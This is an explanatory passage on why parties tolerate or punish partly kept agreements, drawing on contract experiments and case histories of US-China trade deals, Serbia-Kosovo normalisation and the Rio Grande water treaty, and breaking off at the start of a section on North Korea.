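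A written contract affects how much people ask for. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, had a seller and a buyer agree on a price for delivery on Wednesday before they knew which day the buyer would need the goods. The goods were worth 100 to the buyer on the day they were needed and 50 on any other. If the buyer needed them on a different day, the seller could offer to change the delivery day for an extra charge. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday at the original price, so the buyer gained from accepting any charge below 50.

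Other pairs bargained over the same sums without a contract. Sellers with a contract asked for extra charges that were 45 per cent lower than those sought by sellers without one, and buyers with a contract were more likely to reject a charge of any given size. Bartling and Schmidt compare this with a field experiment in India, where wholesalers of custom-made pens often refused to renegotiate a price when the other side tried to exploit their commitment to the deal.

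This complicates the earlier calculation, in which Downland would pay up to 6 for works that Upland already owes. Downland's ministers might refuse to pay 5 because the agreement entitles them to the works for nothing. The seller in the experiment was not in breach, since the contract did not require delivery until Wednesday. People would presumably resist more if asked to pay for something the contract already required.

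Contracts can also encourage investment when the parties can renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants on option contracts, which let one party decide later whether to trade on terms fixed in advance. Participants invested significantly more with such a contract than without one, although standard theory predicts that the contract is useless if the parties can renegotiate it.

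### From students to governments and companies

In the Santa Barbara game, keeping a promise cost B $4, whereas a sewage works costs millions and the minister has to justify the spending to colleagues and voters. These experiments cannot show whether people would still want to keep their word when doing so costs that much. Governments and companies also have reputations to protect, which could make them more reliable than anonymous students.

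Anonymity in these experiments probably makes leniency look less risky than it is in practice. When Ana let a breach pass, only Ben knew, and she soon moved on to a new partner. If Downland tolerates a half-finished plant, its other neighbours may notice, just as rival AI companies may when a government excuses one of them.

The accidents were also random and brief. In a real agreement, a reluctant province can fall short every year for the same reason, and a player who waited for two breaches in a row would punish the province in the third year. The experiments therefore help explain why people overlook an isolated failure, but not why a government would tolerate a lasting one, as it does in Mertha and Pahre's model. The players also carried out their own decisions instead of managing an implementer, so a punishment always fell on the person who had made the choice, or whose choice the computer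 had reversed.

Finally, Ana could not bring up a breach she had overlooked in round 7 to get a better deal on something else, so the gains from leniency in these games came entirely from restoring cooperation. To test whether people also tolerate breaches to gain leverage, researchers would have to let players save a complaint and trade it for a concession in a later negotiation.

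## Case history: United States–China agreements, 1992 to 2026

Governments can save a complaint for later, unlike the players in these games. The United States has complained about unkept Chinese promises since the early 1990s, first over pirated music and software and later over the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020. For most of these promises, China is the obligated party and the United States the entitled party.

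### Three agreements on intellectual property

American trade law lets the government impose tariffs on countries that fail to protect American patents and copyrights. The United States threatened China with such tariffs in 1991, and in January 1992 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. China promised to grant patents on medicines and chemicals, join the main international copyright convention, and protect software. Within about two years it had passed most of the promised laws, but it enforced them weakly and unauthorized copying continued.

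Mertha and Pahre reconstructed this history from interviews. Enforcement differed from the laws largely because Beijing could change a statute itself but needed local officials to raid a factory or fine a shopkeeper.

The next agreement was therefore about enforcement. In February 1995 the United States announced 100 per cent tariffs on just over $1 billion of Chinese goods, and negotiators reached a deal on the day the tariffs were due to start. China agreed to a long plan of raids, customs checks and factory inspections, but carried out hardly any of it.

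Local officials had little reason to help enforce the agreements. Plants that pressed pirate CDs brought in jobs and revenue, and some had backing from local government bodies. Officials with orders from Beijing could warn owners before a raid, impose trivial fines, or close a plant and ignore its reopening elsewhere, and still have something to report.

Beijing had to work out which of the many American demands were serious, because the 1995 text did not rank them. In 1996 the United States again threatened tariffs, on about $2 billion of goods. Its negotiators kept returning to the CD plants, and Beijing concluded that these mattered most. The Americans needed an outcome that would pass what they called the "red face test", meaning that they could tell Congress and the copyright industry without blushing that China was complying. Closed plants worked for this because anyone could count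 them. China closed 15, and the two governments settled in June. Closing plants remained the main thing China did to meet the 1996 agreement.

The United States never collected the tariffs it had threatened. They would have raised costs for American importers, and China had said it would retaliate against American exporters. The tariffs would also have done little for software companies and film studios, which wanted sales in China. Once China had signed a new agreement, punishing it for breaking the old one would have put the new promises at risk.

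Even so, each threat produced an agreement, which is hard to explain with Mertha and Pahre's model. If everyone had known that Washington would not impose the tariffs, Beijing would have had no reason to settle just before a deadline, so it presumably thought the threat might be real. The model also predicts that each agreement in a series will add less than the one before, but the 1996 agreement seems to have changed more than the 1995 one. The likely reason is that Beijing had learned in the meantime what Washington wanted, and the model does not allow for learning.

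Mertha and Pahre also knew this history when they published their model, so the model's fit with the three agreements is fairly weak evidence for it. Phase One, signed 15 years after their article, is a better test.

### What China promised in 2020

The Phase One agreement grew out of a dispute in which the United States did impose tariffs. In 2017 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces American trade agreements, opened an investigation of China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It concluded that China was forcing foreign companies to hand over technology and stealing trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), the United States then put tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China put tariffs on $110 billion of American goods.

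President Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed the agreement on 15 January 2020. The United States conceded fairly little on tariffs. It cut one rate from 15 to 7.5 per cent, suspended a planned increase, and kept most of its other tariffs.

China made two kinds of promise. The first was to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate of purchases. The increase consisted of $32 billion of farm products, $52.4 billion of energy, $77.7 billion of manufactured goods and $37.9 billion of services.

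The second kind was structural, meaning changes to Chinese rules and practices. China agreed to strengthen trade secret protection, partly by shifting the burden of proof to the accused company once the owner of a secret had shown certain facts. It agreed not to make technology transfer a condition of doing business for foreign companies. It also agreed to open parts of its farm and financial markets and to decide on new genetically modified crops within 24 months.

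Some of these promises required little of China. It agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate in the country, but did not agree to license them. It also promised not to force companies to transfer technology. Because it had always denied doing this, it could claim to be complying whether or not it changed its behaviour.

Negotiators had also left out the subsidies and industrial plans that had started the dispute. Jamieson Greer, who took part in the talks and later became the US Trade Representative, recalled a broader draft that covered industrial subsidies (Li, 2026, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*). He said it went to the top of the Chinese government and came back with changes that made clear Beijing would not give way on some of these issues.

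### How much China carried out

The purchases are the easiest part to check. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the total two-year commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, so China bought roughly $318 billion, or 59 per cent of the target. Using Census Bureau data, the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress and not for the President, finds that China met 60 per cent of its commitment for goods, and about 57 per cent with services included.

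On USTR's figures, China delivered none of the promised $200 billion increase over 2017, even though its purchases reached nearly 60 per cent of the $535 billion target. About $335 billion of that target was what China would have bought in two years at the 2017 rate, and it bought about $17 billion less than that.

However, 2017 was the last year before the tariffs, and trade had fallen far by the time the two sides signed. The American Soybean Association testified at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025), that the value of soybean exports to China fell by 76 per cent between 2017 and 2018. American exporters probably did gain from the agreement compared with the worst of the trade war. The US Meat Export Federation's *China Not Standing By Phase One Commitments* (2025) reports that red meat exports to China thrived under Phase One and passed $3.5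 billion in 2022, although the federation now complains that China is no longer keeping its side of the agreement.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the shortfall partly to the pandemic, which began as the agreement took effect, and partly to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. Unlike the pandemic, the search for other suppliers was China's choice. China also rushed shipping containers home from American ports before exporters could refill them, which may have reduced some American sales.

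The soybean growers add that the target was unrealistic. China's importers buy American beans when they are cheaper than South American ones. To meet the target, importers would have had to buy American beans even when Brazilian beans cost less, or buy so many when American beans were cheaper that the price rose. The growers estimate that China reached about 77 per cent of its target for farm products, well above the overall rate.

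The promise on genetically modified crops went much worse. The American Seed Trade Association testified that an approval now takes 69 months on average, almost three times the agreed limit of 24 months, and that two products had been waiting for at least nine years. It also said that the committee responsible for approvals gives companies too little notice of its meetings to prepare, and asks for studies inside China that have little to do with how the product will be used. The association represents the companies that want the approvals, but the agreed limit makes the complaint about delays easier to check than most others.

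For years before Phase One, according to the same testimony, companies could get approvals only after meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. If so, China was using approvals as concessions at summits, and its leaders could speed up the committee when they had a reason to. China was not yet withholding anything it owed under Phase One, because it had not agreed to the 24-month limit.

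American ethanol producers suffered something like the hold-up problem. Phase One listed ethanol among the products that would count towards China's purchases. The Renewable Fuels Association testified that the industry expanded production and improved its transport links in response, then lost significant sums because China did not carry out the agreement. These losses came from relying on a promise more than from extortion, since nobody appears to have asked the producers for a new concession.

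### Five years of complaint

Phase One had its own procedure for such disputes. A party could take a complaint to a designated office of the other government, then to more senior officials. If they had not resolved it after 90 days, either side could take "proportionate" action. The agreement did not provide for an outside judge or specify what the action might be. A group led by the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier was also supposed to meet every six months to discuss unresolved issues.

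For the next five years, USTR reports only "engagement" with China over its concerns. It imposed no tariff for the missed purchases. In May 2024 it raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors, steel and some other goods by 25 to 100 per cent, but the legal basis was the original investigation of Chinese technology policy, which had come up for a four-year review.

Penalizing China for breaking its promise to buy more soybeans would have been expensive for the United States. Soybean growers cited government estimates that the first trade war had cost American agriculture more than $27 billion, with soybeans accounting for 71 per cent of the loss. China still bought 54 per cent of American soybean exports in the 2023–24 season. Any new tariff on China would probably have led to another Chinese tariff on soybeans, so the United States had good reason to tolerate the broken promise.

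However, the United States never withdrew most of the tariffs it had imposed before Phase One. The tariffs predated the agreement, so they could not have been a punishment for breaking it, but they still hurt China while it was falling short. Officials who wanted to look tough on China could point to these tariffs without adding more.

### The investigation of October 2025

On 24 October 2025, USTR opened another Section 301 investigation of China, this one into whether it had carried out Phase One. The investigation turned a complaint about purchases that had ended in 2021 into a formal case. American and Chinese negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur the next day, and Trump and President Xi Jinping held a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

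USTR alleged failures on intellectual property, forced technology transfer, agriculture and financial services, as well as the $217 billion shortfall. It invited comments on whether to respond with tariffs, fees on Chinese services or import restrictions, and on how much trade these should cover. If USTR finds that China has denied American rights under a trade agreement, the law directs it to take "all appropriate and feasible" action, though the President can decide what that means. The government is therefore free to wait while the investigation is open, but would be under pressure to act after such a finding.

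USTR's notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure, which surprised the law firm Baker Botts. The firm's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigation into China's implementation of Phase One* (2025) points out that the procedure was meant to stop trade disputes from escalating and affecting the wider relationship. The procedure seems to be optional, because the agreement says a party "may" submit an appeal, so ignoring it was not necessarily a breach. Baker Botts could not tell whether the United States had already tried the procedure, still meant to use it, or thought it was pointless. USTR had asked China for consultations, but as a step required by American law.

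Baker Botts also noted that USTR could have taken an easier route under Section 306 of the same Act, which lets the agency take further action when a country is not carrying out an agreement that settled an earlier Section 301 case. Phase One was such an agreement. The firm did not explain why USTR opened a new investigation instead. USTR may have done so because a new case, with its own notice and public hearing, was more visible to the Chinese negotiators who were about to begin talks in Kuala Lumpur.

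The Busan meeting produced a one-year truce. Each side suspended some of its tariffs and other restrictions, and China promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. American exporters had shipped nearly 25 million tonnes to China in the 2023–24 season, and soybean growers complained that the new amounts were below the status quo. As Downs and colleagues would expect, a promise to continue buying roughly the usual amount proved easier to keep than one to buy $200 billion more. The two governments had again signed an agreement on farm purchases without settling what to do about the previous one.

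The investigation continued after the truce. At the December hearing, ethanol producers supported it, while soybean growers had "strong reservations". The growers feared that a new case would disturb the government's existing talks with China, and they wanted the government to use those talks to hold China to its Phase One promises. In effect, they were asking the government to use the old breach as leverage in those talks without acting on it.

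### China's account

China denies that it broke the agreement. In February 2026 Greer said that the investigation would continue and might lead to tariffs, and the Chinese commerce ministry replied soon after. People's Daily's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally* reports the ministry's position that China had worked hard to carry out the agreement despite the pandemic, broken supply chains and a weak world economy. The ministry said China had met its commitments on intellectual property and on opening its financial and farm markets on schedule, and had "fully" delivered on expanding trade.

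The ministry accused the United States of violating the spirit of the agreement by tightening export controls, restricting investment and adding other measures that made normal trade harder. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs* (2026), the ministry had made this argument in a 2025 white paper and promised to take "all necessary measures" if the investigation led to tariffs.

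The claim about trade is hard to reconcile with the purchase figures, even after allowing for the pandemic. American export controls may explain some of the shortfall in China's purchases of advanced manufactured goods, but they can hardly explain why it bought too little ethanol. The claim about intellectual property is harder to judge, because a government can change its laws on time and still enforce them badly, as China did after 1992.

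China's complaint that the United States violated the "spirit" of the agreement is weaker than a claim that it broke a particular provision, but it gives China an answer whenever the Americans bring up the missed purchases. Each government now has an old grievance to raise in negotiations, and no outside judge can rule on either one.

### The position at the end of 2026

USTR seems to have made no finding on Phase One by early December 2026. Its list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, already included investigations from March 2026 but gave only a start date for the Phase One case. The new tariffs USTR proposed for China on 25 November came from one of those later investigations, which concerns excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies.

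The table compares the Phase One case with the other main American trade measures against China under Section 301.

| Subject of the complaint | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced technology transfer and theft of trade secrets | Tariffs first imposed in 2018 and 2019 | Mostly in force, some at higher rates |
| Shipbuilding | Port fees on Chinese ships and related duties | Suspended in November 2025; USTR proposed a further suspension to 9 January 2027 |
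| Older types of computer chip | Tariff | Set at zero until June 2027 |
| Excess manufacturing capacity | Tariffs of up to 10 or 20 per cent | Proposed; hearings begin on 25 January 2027 |
| Failure to carry out Phase One | None proposed | Investigation open |

The United States has repeatedly prepared penalties and then held them back. USTR said the longer suspension of the port fees was meant to allow further negotiation with China, according to Legal 500's *USTR Proposes 2-Month Extension Of Suspension Of Section 301 Maritime Actions* (2026). Its proposal on excess capacity also keeps higher tariffs in reserve. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives the basic rates for China, and The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that USTR may go as high as 40 per cent if it considers talks or existing commitments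 unsatisfactory. China does much the same. The Straits Times' *China extends probes into US trade barriers until December* (2026) reports that Beijing postponed the end of two investigations of American trade practices, and with it any retaliation, to 27 December.

Like the earlier promises, those made at Busan are now not being fully carried out. In September 2026, Trump and Xi extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In November, Greer asked China for "concrete actions" on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

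China's reply is the clearest example of withheld performance in this history. At the September summit, the two sides had agreed on an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. VietnamPlus' *Mỹ và Trung Quốc gia hạn một số biện pháp đình chiến* (2026), citing the trade newsletter Inside Trade, reports that a Chinese commerce official said China would keep its promise to buy American farm products only if both sides made these cuts. USTR reads the arrangement more narrowly, as only identifying goods that the two governments would exempt from future tariffs and might consider for reductions.

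The ministry's public wording was milder. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *何立峰与贝森特和格里尔通话 严正关切美对华经贸限制* (2026), it said it was open to expanding its purchases if the tariff cuts took effect. This wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether China was placing a condition on purchases it already owed or on additional ones. China also has a better excuse for waiting if the purchases and tariff cuts were always meant to go together.

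The same newspaper cites a Reuters report that the United States had slowed its approval of aircraft parts for China and limited supplies to the Chinese plane maker Comac. Reuters' sources said the aim was to use China's dependence on American suppliers as a bargaining chip. If this is right, each government was withholding something the other needed while complaining that the other was not keeping its word.

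### Does Phase One fit the model?

The United States imposed no penalty for the missed purchases, as Mertha and Pahre's model predicts. American exporters also seem to have been better off with the partly kept agreement than during the trade war, which is consistent with the model. But in the model, the entitled party doesn't punish the shortfall because it expected it and could punish it only by ending the agreement. Neither condition fits Phase One well.

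American negotiators may have expected some shortfall, though they did not foresee the pandemic. The purchase targets were very ambitious, and the soybean growers thought China could meet the farm target only by ignoring prices. Greer's story about the broader draft also suggests that the negotiators had a good idea of what Beijing would refuse to do. But the story is about demands they dropped from the text, so it does not show that they expected China to break the promises that stayed in.

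The United States could also have punished China without ending Phase One, either by raising the tariffs it was still collecting or by using the 90-day procedure and then taking proportionate action. The likely cost to farmers is a simpler explanation for its restraint and would apply whether or not anyone had foreseen the shortfall.

Another problem is that the implementer in the model carries out the same share of every provision, whereas China reached 77 per cent of the farm target, missed the overall target by more, and took almost three times as long as promised to approve new crops. Different bodies were responsible for each of these, so a version with several implementers would suit Phase One better.

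The prediction has become harder to apply since October 2025. The United States has still not retaliated, because an investigation is not a penalty. But it has threatened to, and in the original model an entitled party has no reason to make a threat that it is known to be unwilling to carry out. As in 1995 and 1996, the threat makes sense only if Beijing is unsure whether Washington will follow through.

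### A stored complaint or a convenient one?

American officials kept raising the complaint for five years, so they could still use it in 2025, whether or not anyone had planned to. This leaves open whether they deliberately saved it for later.

There is little sign before 2025 that US officials were saving up the complaint about China's noncompliance to use as leverage later. USTR describes those years as an attempt to get China to carry out its commitments. It would be unlikely to admit to such a plan, but other evidence also counts against one. The presidency changed parties in 2021 and again in 2025, so officials who saved the complaint in 2022 would have been saving it for a rival administration. Officials trying to build a strong case could also have used the agreement's dispute procedure to create a formal record of China's failures, but USTR cites no such record.

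The timing of the investigation suggests opportunism. USTR opened it just before important talks, about four years after the purchase period ended. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, and Greer named Section 301 as one of the legal routes to new ones. This made the open case against China more useful, which USTR could not have planned.

Greer told Furman (2026), in *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*, that trade commitments are enforced "through tariffs or market access restrictions" and credited the President's tariffs with creating "a lot of new leverage" for negotiations. But when asked in February 2026 about higher tariffs on China, he denied any intention to escalate and said that the United States wanted to keep to its existing deal, according to VnEconomy's *Đại diện thương mại Mỹ*. A government that values leverage from tariffs but wants to keep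 its existing deal has a reason to keep an investigation open without finishing it.

USTR's pace since then suggests that it is deliberately keeping the complaint open. It held its hearing on Phase One in December 2025 and has apparently issued no finding in the year since. Its investigations of excess capacity began in March 2026, more than four months after the Phase One case, and by November it had reached findings on 14 economies. The agency has only about 250 staff, however, and may have put the larger excess capacity investigations first. An American offer to drop the Phase One case in return for a Chinese concession would confirm that the delay was deliberate, but neither government has announced one.

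## Case histories: Serbia and Kosovo, the Rio Grande, and North Korea

China could have bought more American goods if it had wanted to badly enough, so the Phase One dispute was largely about incentives. The causes are more mixed in three other disputes. Serbia and Kosovo disagree about whether Kosovo is a country, Mexico has sometimes been short of the water it owes the United States, and North Korea and the United States each doubted that the other would follow through.

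### Serbia and Kosovo: an association that nobody built

Kosovo, where about 93 per cent of the people are ethnic Albanians, declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Serbia still regards it as a Serbian province, and five EU members do not recognise it either. Serbia and Kosovo have both sought EU membership. The EU has mediated between them since 2011 and expects them to settle their relations before they join.

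In the Brussels Agreement of April 2013, Kosovo promised to let its Serb-majority municipalities form an association to handle matters such as schools, health care and planning. Serbia promised to let Kosovo's police, courts and electoral authorities take over in northern Kosovo, where most people are Serbs and Serbia still ran public services.

Serbia carried out much of its part. According to the European Institute of Peace's *Normalization of Kosovo-Serbia Relations* (2025), Kosovo's police took on 287 of the 337 officers Serbia had listed. Other Kosovo institutions took on 479 of the 735 members of Civil Protection, a Serb security organisation. The northern municipalities held their first elections under Kosovo law in November 2013, and 40 judges and 13 prosecutors later joined Kosovo's courts.

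Kosovo never set up the association. In August 2015 the two governments agreed on its main features in a further text, *Association/Community of Serb majority municipalities in Kosovo* (2015), which a database record lists as unsigned. Kosovo's president then asked the country's Constitutional Court to review the text. The judges found that its principles did not entirely meet constitutional standards (Stanicek, *Belgrade-Pristina dialogue*, 2025).

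The European Institute of Peace points out that the judges assumed the association would go ahead and objected to three features that a careful drafter could easily avoid. The government could therefore have removed the legal obstacle, although many people in Kosovo believe that the court rejected the association altogether. The political obstacle was more serious, because many voters feared a copy of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia, which they blame for paralysing the Bosnian state.

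Serbia also failed to keep its 2011 agreements to recognise Kosovo's university diplomas and to return copies of land records that Serbian officials had removed in 1999. Serbia's Constitutional Court ruled against both agreements. The EU paid Serbia to scan the land records, and Serbia finished the scanning but still has more than four million documents to hand over.

By November 2015 each government had a grievance it could use to justify its delay. Kosovo's government had made the association conditional on Serbia closing its remaining institutions in the north, according to Koha's *There will be no Association without removal of parallel structures* (2015). Kosovo's chief negotiator accused Serbia of "sabotage" in Kosovapress' *Tahiri sends report to EU on implementation of Brussels agreements*.

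In November 2022 Serb mayors, judges and police officers in northern Kosovo resigned together, reversing much of what Serbia's side had delivered. They were protesting what they saw as Kosovo's breaches, especially a decision to abolish Serbian-issued number plates bearing the names of Kosovo towns. Kosovo's authority in the north had grown for nearly ten years without it setting up the association, but it lost most of the Serb participation in its institutions within days.

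### An agreement that neither side signed

The EU responded with a new agreement. In February 2023 Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, accepted its 11 articles in Brussels, and in March, at Ohrid in North Macedonia, they accepted an annex on implementation. Serbia was to recognise Kosovo's documents and symbols and stop opposing its membership of international organisations. Kosovo was to give its Serbs "an appropriate level of self-management", which the EU takes to mean the association. Kurti was willing to sign the agreement, but Vučić refused to.

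Both sides expressed reservations almost at once. Vučić said at Ohrid that they had agreed "on some points, not on all points". Kosovo's president, Vjosa Osmani, said later that month that Western governments had pushed her country into the article on self-management. These remarks fit Mertha and Pahre's idea that negotiators accept agreements they expect to be only partly carried out, though here both sides seem to have accepted mainly because the mediators pressured them.

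Under the annex, each party must carry out its obligations independently of the other, and neither may block any article. Both governments have still attached conditions. In January 2026, Serbia's negotiator told the EU envoy that visible progress required concrete steps towards the association, according to Radio Evropa e Lirë's *Petkoviq i thotë Sorensenit se përparimi në dialogun me Kosovën "kushtëzohet" me Asociacionin*.

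Kurti had his own demands that week. He wanted Serbia to sign the agreement and hand over Milan Radoičić, a Kosovo Serb politician who had accepted responsibility for a deadly attack on Kosovo's police in September 2023. He also wanted Serbia to withdraw a December 2023 letter in which its prime minister accepted the agreement only as far as it did not imply recognition of Kosovo. An EU envoy had reported in 2024 that Serbia had already withdrawn the letter.

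### Who performs first

The two governments can remain stuck even if both would gain from carrying out the agreement. Suppose each government's next step sets it back 3 units and benefits the other by 5. Each gains 2 if both act, but a government that acts alone loses 3. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other will follow is above 60 per cent, and after years of unkept promises neither government is likely to put it that high.

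The first mover can accept a lower chance that the other side will reciprocate if it can undo its own step. If it can recover 2 of the 3, it risks losing only 1, and the required chance falls to just over 33 per cent. For example, Serb police officers could resign from Kosovo's force, which may have made it easier for Serbia to let them join. But a step that one side can undo is worth less to the other, as Kosovo discovered when Serb officers resigned in 2022.

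The parties can also divide the steps. With ten equal parts, the first mover risks only 0.3 at a time. Dividing the steps worked fairly well for number plates. From 2011 Serbia made drivers with "Republic of Kosovo" plates swap them for temporary Serbian ones. In 2021 the two sides agreed to cover each other's state symbols with stickers, and around the start of 2024 they dropped the stickers. This resembles the series of small improvements in Mertha and Pahre's model, but the steps in 2021 and 2023 followed tensions in the north, and the model doesn't include crises.

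The main obligations are much harder to divide. Kosovo fears that it could never abolish the association once it existed, and Serbia fears that any act treating Kosovo as a state would amount to permanent recognition. In its 2025 report on Kosovo, quoted by Stanicek, the European Commission proposes that both start in parallel, with Kosovo beginning to set up the association while Serbia begins to recognise documents and institutions. Neither would then have to go first, but each could still stop after a token start, so someone would need to check that both continued.

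### Eighty per cent or twenty

Measuring compliance between Serbia and Kosovo first requires deciding what counts as an agreement. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Brussels agreements between Kosovo and Serbia* explains that counts of 33, 36 and 47 agreements are all correct in some way, because some of the roughly 50 documents are revisions of earlier ones or plans for carrying them out. Gashi and Novaković (2020), in *Brussels Agreements between Kosovo and Serbia*, grouped the documents into 21 agreements and found that the parties had carried out about 80 per cent.

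Osmani, then a member of Kosovo's parliament, had given a very different figure two years earlier. In Periskopi's *Kosovo, Serbia on mutual charges of failure to implement agreements* (2018), she said Serbia had left more than 90 per cent of the agreements unimplemented, apparently counting every agreement it had violated at least in part.

A joint team from Belgrade and Pristina scored each article of the 2023 agreement from 0 (nothing done) to 4 (full implementation) in *Shadow Report on the Kosovo-Serbia Normalisation Process* (Pavković and Gashi, 2026).

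| | Serbia | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that apply | 9 | 9 |
| Partially implemented (2 points) | 1 | 4 |
| Early stage (1 point) | 3 | 2 |
| Not implemented (0 points) | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 36 | 5 | 10 |
| Score | 13.9% | 27.8% |

Neither side has fully implemented any article. The overall score, including the EU's own duties, is 21.1 per cent. The scores are less exact than they look. Pavković and Gashi rate Kosovo one level higher on two articles in their discussion than in the table, and the higher ratings would raise its score to 33 per cent. Kosovo also earns points for not claiming to represent Serbia internationally, although it had no wish to represent Serbia.

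The annex scores higher overall, at 45.5 per cent, largely because several of its points are formalities. For instance, both sides received full marks for accepting that the annex is part of the agreement.

The 2020 study covered many practical agreements on subjects such as customs stamps and vehicle insurance, while the 2026 study covers one agreement about the most contentious political questions. Their figures of 80 and 21 per cent therefore do not show that compliance collapsed between 2020 and 2026. Neither percentage is much of a guide to the association, which can count as only one item however much it matters to the parties.

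### The EU as guarantor

Serbia puts much of the blame on the EU. Saicic (2026), in *The Brussels Agreement 13 years on*, reports that Vučić called the missing association embarrassing but held the agreement's guarantors responsible. Saicic maintains that Belgrade met all its obligations, but the missing diplomas and land records contradict this. Saicic also maintains that Pristina evidently takes the EU's failure to impose consequences as tacit permission to do nothing.

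Kosovo complains that the EU punished it but not Serbia. After violence in northern Kosovo injured 92 NATO peacekeepers in May 2023, the EU imposed financial and diplomatic measures on Kosovo, which it began to lift only in late 2025. In April 2024, Serbia voted against Kosovo's membership in the Council of Europe's assembly. *Reviving Kosovo-Serbia Normalization Talks* (Pavković, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) calls that vote a clear violation of the 2023 agreement, but reports that Hungary vetoed financial penalties for Serbia. The European Commission can take an EU member to court without asking the other members, but it had no such power over Serbia, which is not a member.

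The EU designed its main reward badly. It was to hold a donors' conference within 150 days, though it never did, and any money would have depended on full implementation of the agreement. A government that took one difficult step would therefore have earned nothing unless both sides took all the others.

Pavković and Gashi conclude that the way the process is designed has made it rational for both governments not to implement agreements. Voters punish concessions, the agreements are vague enough to support either side's excuses, and the EU rarely penalizes delay. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, met the two leaders separately in New York in September 2026, but The New Union Post's *The latest attempt to revive the Belgrade-Pristina Dialogue* (2026) reports that she failed to restart the talks.

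### The Rio Grande: a debt measured in water

Mexico's compliance on the Rio Grande is unusually easy to measure. A 1944 treaty requires it to deliver 1.75 million acre-feet of water to the United States every five years, an average of 350,000 a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The United States must deliver 1.5 million acre-feet to Mexico every year from the Colorado River. A joint commission measures the flows, so the two governments seldom argue about how much water has arrived.

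The treaty gives Mexico leeway on when it delivers water. If an "extraordinary drought", which the negotiators did not define, leaves Mexico short at the end of a five-year cycle, Mexico may make up the difference in the next one. The treaty also cancels Mexico's water debt if the American share of the two main border reservoirs fills up. Mexican officials therefore have some reason to wait, because one very wet season could erase the debt.

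Mexico built up a large water debt in the 1990s and did not clear it until 2005. In 2020 it nearly missed another deadline. The federal government tried to release water from La Boquilla dam in the state of Chihuahua, but local farmers, who needed it for their crops, drove soldiers away and occupied the dam. A protester died in the unrest. Mexico met the deadline with days to spare by transferring water it already held in the border reservoirs. The federal government had signed the treaty, but it could not easily make Chihuahua's farmers give up the water.

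The next cycle ended in October 2025 with a much larger shortfall. Texas Public Radio's *Both sides are running out of water* (2026) gives an American estimate of nearly 986 million cubic metres, about 46 per cent of the five-year quota. Drought was a major cause. The shortage badly hurt southern Texas, where the state's last sugar mill closed in 2024 and researchers at Texas A&M University estimated the 2023 economic loss at almost a billion dollars.

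The United States had tolerated earlier shortfalls, partly because the treaty allowed Mexico to carry them forward. In 2025 it began using other issues as leverage. In March it refused Mexico's request for a special delivery of Colorado River water to Tijuana, which was lawful because the treaty did not require the delivery. In April President Trump threatened tariffs, and Mexico promised more water later that month.

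In December the United States made another threat, this time of a 5 per cent tariff. Mexico then agreed to start releasing 202,000 acre-feet within days (Collins, 2025, *U.S., Mexico reach long-sought after water shortage agreement under 1944 treaty*). In February 2026 it committed to delivering at least the treaty's average annual amount every year. The five-year total stayed the same, but Mexico lost much of its freedom to wait for rain, and the United States could now complain about a shortfall after one year instead of five.

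The first results were poor. In FreshPlaza's *U.S. farmers face water shortfall as Mexico misses treaty targets*, a Texas congresswoman said Mexico looked likely to miss a target for the end of March. She had drafted a provision that would let the Secretary of State withhold American money from Mexico in response. By late October, however, Mexico had delivered the full 350,000 acre-feet for the first year. According to Sánchez Jiménez (2026) in *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought*, the American agriculture secretary confirmed this but still asked for the water Mexico owed from before.

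The old debt seems to have hardly changed. El Imparcial's *México entrega 431 millones de metros cúbicos de agua a Estados Unidos* (2026) puts the delivery at 431 million cubic metres, almost exactly the annual minimum, which leaves little or nothing for repayment. To clear a debt of about 800,000 acre-feet over the remaining four years of the cycle, Mexico would have to deliver about 550,000 acre-feet a year, 57 per cent more than the minimum.

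Mexico's deliveries suggest that its shortfall was partly a choice. The agriculture secretary said in December 2025 that Mexico had delivered more water in the past year than in the previous four combined. The tariff threats came during that year, but so did the end of the five-year cycle, when Mexico would have been under pressure anyway. Changes in rainfall could also explain some of the increase. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has promised to protect drinking water and part of the irrigation supply, and to modernise irrigation so that northern farms use less water. Unlike a tariff, better irrigation would address the underlying shortage.

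### North Korea: a sequence of alternating steps

When the United States and North Korea negotiated the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, and it was building two larger ones. The United States offered to arrange for two modern reactors less suited to making weapons. Neither side trusted the other to act first, so the negotiators divided the exchange into stages.

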